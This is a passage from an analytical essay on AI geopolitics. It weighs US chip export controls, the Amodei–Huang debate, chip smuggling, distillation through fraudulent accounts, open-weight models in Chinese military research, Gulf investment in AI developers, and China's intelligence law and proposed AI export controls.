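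The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. According to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. A developer that supports the controls for security reasons therefore can't count on the government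 to apply them for those reasons alone.

Congress may soon make the rules harder to relax. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three export control bills. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The other two concern tracking exported chips and restricting chipmaking machines.

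### Amodei and Huang on selling chips to China

Amodei wants strict controls to give democracies a longer lead over China. His case depends on three factual claims: that a lack of computing power limits Chinese developers, that China cannot soon make enough good chips itself, and that the United States can enforce the controls.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that America is better off if the world runs AI on American technology. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate that Americans should get the best chips first and have more of them than anyone else, which is compatible with selling some to China. He has also argued that Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips will pay Huawei and others to develop replacements, which will then compete with Nvidia everywhere. His case therefore holds only if sales to China slow the Chinese chip industry and don't leave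 American customers short.

The evidence that computing power matters is good but not overwhelming. DeepSeek's founder complained about the chip ban, but Chinese developers are only months behind American ones with a fraction of America's computing capacity. They evidently make up for much of the shortage, whether through better methods, rented chips or learning from American models.

Huang's prediction about replacements has some support in China. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who think American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. But Chinese officials were already discouraging companies from buying some Nvidia chips in 2025, when Nvidia was allowed to sell them. If Beijing wants a domestic industry regardless of American policy, American sales will help Chinese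 developers in the meantime without keeping them dependent on American chips for long.

Enforcement has been the weakest part of Amodei's case, partly because of Nvidia's record. In 2025 Anthropic cited smugglers who had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy bump and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales", and in May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. In December 2026 he told senators he had probably become aware around 2025 that smuggling might be happening.

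The senators mostly asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese firms. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire cites New York Times reporting that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singapore entity took ownership and about three weeks after the United States tightened its rules on Chinese-owned buyers. Megaspeed had no customers then and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia put it on a "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it reportedly kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers.

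American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped to smuggle chips into China, which the company denies. Huang testified that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. He had resigned in November over reports of, among other things, a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Beijing called the spying allegations groundless. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Nvidia reinstated him within two weeks and that Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by him. Whatever investigators conclude about Huang, a buyer with Chinese connections became a Singaporean one through a few days of paperwork. McGuire also points out that the controls still don't stop sales to Chinese firms inside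 the United States.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both have a commercial interest in their positions on chip export controls. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter before it stopped shipping them in November (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). It also led the lobbying that removed an earlier export control measure from the 2025 defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Anthropic sells no chips and competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. But Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so Amodei is also arguing against the interests of one of Anthropic's backers.

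On balance, the evidence supports Amodei on the best chips, since China still wants them and can't yet make equivalents in quantity. Huang's argument is stronger for older chips that Chinese companies can nearly match. Nvidia has stopped selling even those. Its chair, Harvey Jones, linked the decision to "national security dynamics" in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

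### Customers under Chinese ownership

American law restricts selling access to models much less than exporting chips, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its exclusion to Chinese-controlled companies anywhere, including those more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by Chinese companies. This rule bars a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, from using Claude, but not a Singapore company founded and owned by Chinese emigrants.

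Anthropic gave two reasons for not serving Chinese firms. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and the firms could use Claude to improve competing models or build military applications. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue, so this choice cost it more than losing the Pentagon award.

The main objection is that the rule punishes companies for their owners' nationality. A Chinese-owned games studio in Dublin may pose no danger. Anthropic could judge each customer by what it does, but it would have to rely on what the customer told it. The studio might also have to obey an order from Beijing that Anthropic never hears about. An ownership test is cruder but much easier to apply. As with the chip rules, owners can evade it by hiding behind a new company, as some investigators suspect happened with Megaspeed.

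Customers can also use false accounts to hide who they are. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they were training their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek since January 2025. Distillation is a normal way for a company to make a smaller version of its own model, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using it to build competing models.

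Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in 2025 to transfer much of the reasoning ability of its R1 model to smaller models. MiniMax's total was 16 times that and could have made a real difference, while DeepSeek's could at most have helped with particular skills.

DeepSeek wrote in a paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages in its training data contained some text that OpenAI's models had written. This answers the accusation about R1 but not Anthropic's later one about fraudulent accounts. Critics also called the American companies hypocritical, since they had trained on books and websites without asking the authors. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit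 over pirated books. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, and it weakens any claim that learning from someone else's text is theft in itself, but it doesn't make the fraudulent accounts acceptable.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't limit the model to chosen governments. OpenAI blocks users in China from its own services, but in August 2025 it released two open models, gpt-oss, that a Chinese army laboratory can download. The laboratory doesn't need an OpenAI account to use them, so OpenAI can't cut it off the way Microsoft could switch off services for Unit 8200.

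In 2024, Meta learned that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot on its Llama model. Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. According to Reuters, the researchers used one of the smaller Llama models and about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a modest amount for such work. In a separate paper, two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC described using Llama 2 to develop strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air. Neither paper shows that Chinese forces used the results in operations.

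Meta argued that open American models would become a world standard and help the United States more than its rivals. That may be true, since the Pentagon and its allies can also run an open model without depending on the supplier. But Meta was defending open release by its overall effects, not claiming to control who benefited. Mark Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025, writing that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly as they approached superintelligence.

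No American rule specifically controls the export of model weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, with an exemption for published weights, but the Trump administration did not enforce it and formally removed it in the November 2026 rule. The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular company, as it reportedly did in June with a directive to Anthropic about Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

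Withholding weights also achieves less than it did in 2024, because Chinese companies now publish strong models. An American developer could still refuse to publish a model with abilities that no open model has, such as finding serious software flaws, but it gains little by withholding one that only summarises documents about as well as DeepSeek's models do.

### Money and data centres in the Gulf

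In 2024 Anthropic refused Saudi money on national security grounds. In July 2025 WIRED published an internal message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it", but he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it.

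Amodei distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it power over AI. He wanted purely financial investments, and he remained worried about large data centres in the Gulf, where a host government could seize the hardware. The distinction is sound, because a passive shareholder in Abu Dhabi gets a share of the profits, while a government with 100,000 advanced chips on its territory might one day train its own models. But Amodei acknowledged that investors can gain influence without votes, because a company that hopes for their money in the next round has a reason to please them.

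Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic that September, and MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, helped lead a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, any state can buy shares without the company's approval, but Anthropic also depends less on any one investor.

OpenAI has accepted the arrangement that worried Amodei. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, under which it helps governments build data centres and adapts ChatGPT to their languages and public services. In return, it expects partner countries to invest in its American data centres. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", but the first partner was the United Arab Emirates, an absolute monarchy without political parties. The Emirati company G42 was to build a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. Musk's xAI announced a 500-megawatt data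 centre in Saudi Arabia that November.

OpenAI's best argument is that the Gulf states will build AI anyway and might otherwise buy Chinese technology. The American government supported the Abu Dhabi project and has to license the chips, so it can attach conditions. This is a reasonable case for doing business with the Emirates, but it concerns American influence rather than democracy. The police in an autocracy could still use an American model to search for dissidents. To prevent that, OpenAI would need to enforce its ban on mass surveillance against a government that hosts its data centre and whose fund owns some of its shares.

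### Mistral and the French armed forces

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer. The agreement gives all the armed forces, and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission, access to the company's models. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement, and the models run on infrastructure that France controls.

This protects France if a foreign supplier changes its terms, whether by choice or because a foreign government orders it to. But Mistral can see no more of how soldiers use its models than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. French voters elect the government that controls the model, so they have more reason than foreigners to accept this.

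A European government that buys from Mistral avoids depending on an American AI developer, but still depends on American chips and Gulf money. Mistral trains on chips from Nvidia, which is also one of its investors. In May 2025 Mistral joined Nvidia, the Gulf investment fund MGX and a French state bank in a plan for a large data centre campus near Paris.

### Chinese developers and their own state

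A Chinese developer has far less choice about serving its government. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. American officials and companies often cite these articles as proof that any Chinese firm must spy on request.

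Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, argued in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024) that the law's text is vague. It doesn't specify what companies must provide, and it also requires agencies to respect people's rights. But he thinks the wording matters less than the lack of reliable limits on the Chinese state, which could pressure a company without any such law.

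American companies also sometimes have to help their government, for example by handing over foreigners' messages under Section 702. But American and Chinese companies face different consequences for resisting. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon, sued it and won most of one case. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech, and within two weeks they stopped the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group. He largely disappeared from public view for months. A Chinese executive who publicly refused the army would have good reason to expect worse.

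There are many reports of the Chinese military using DeepSeek's models, but the strength of the evidence varies. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that could operate autonomously with DeepSeek's technology. Reuters later found DeepSeek in Chinese military tenders and patents. A senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, but did not publish the evidence. Tenders show what the army wants to buy, but not whether it works. Because anyone can use DeepSeek's open models without the company's help, the tenders are better evidence of the army's interest in the models than of the company's cooperation.

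Other companies face more serious accusations. The United States put Zhipu AI on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise the Chinese military. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba helped the Chinese military target the United States. Both companies rejected the allegations.

China is also seeking more control over where its developers may sell. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A developer would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to serve foreigners through a website or app. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and its aims included preventing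 misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Alibaba might therefore need a licence to install a restricted model for a ministry in Riyadh, but any army could still download the models Alibaba has already published.
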